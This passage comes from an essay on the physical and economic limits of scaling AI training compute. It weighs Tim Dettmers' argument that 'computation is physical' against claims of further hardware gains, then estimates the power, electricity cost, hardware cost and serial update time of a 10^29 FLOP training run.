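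The AI researcher Tim Dettmers relies less on thermodynamics. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he complains that people discuss superintelligence and hardware progress as abstract ideas and forget that "computation is physical" (reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025). Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI replied that present chips are badly underused and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Large clusters already reach about half their theoretical speed, so using them better could at most double their output. The rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from changes such as storing numbers in fewer bits, new chips, or processing more users' requests together. Dettmers is right to ask where future gains will come from, but a slowdown in chip design would be a limit of present engineering that a new design could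 end.

### Power, money and time

Other constraints limit a training run long before the Landauer bound does. Completing 10^29 FLOPs in 100 days would take about 1.3 million Rubin GPUs running at half their peak speed. They would draw 3 gigawatts, before cooling and other equipment. Enough energy exists, but a developer would have to find the power stations and grid connections to supply its sites.

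At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $730 million. If each chip cost $30,000 and lasted four years, 100 days of use would account for about $2.7 billion of the purchase price. In this example, halving the energy per FLOP would reduce the combined cost by only about a tenth. With reversible chips, hardware would be an even larger share of the cost, because they need more of it for the same output.

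More money and power cannot always save time. Training is a series of updates, each of which starts from the weights the last one produced. A million updates at ten seconds each take 116 days, however many chips are available, unless engineers can make each update faster or reduce the number of updates. An AI that designs a drug must also wait for patients to respond to the drug. Better predictions could reduce the number of trials, but a faster computer would not shorten the remaining ones.
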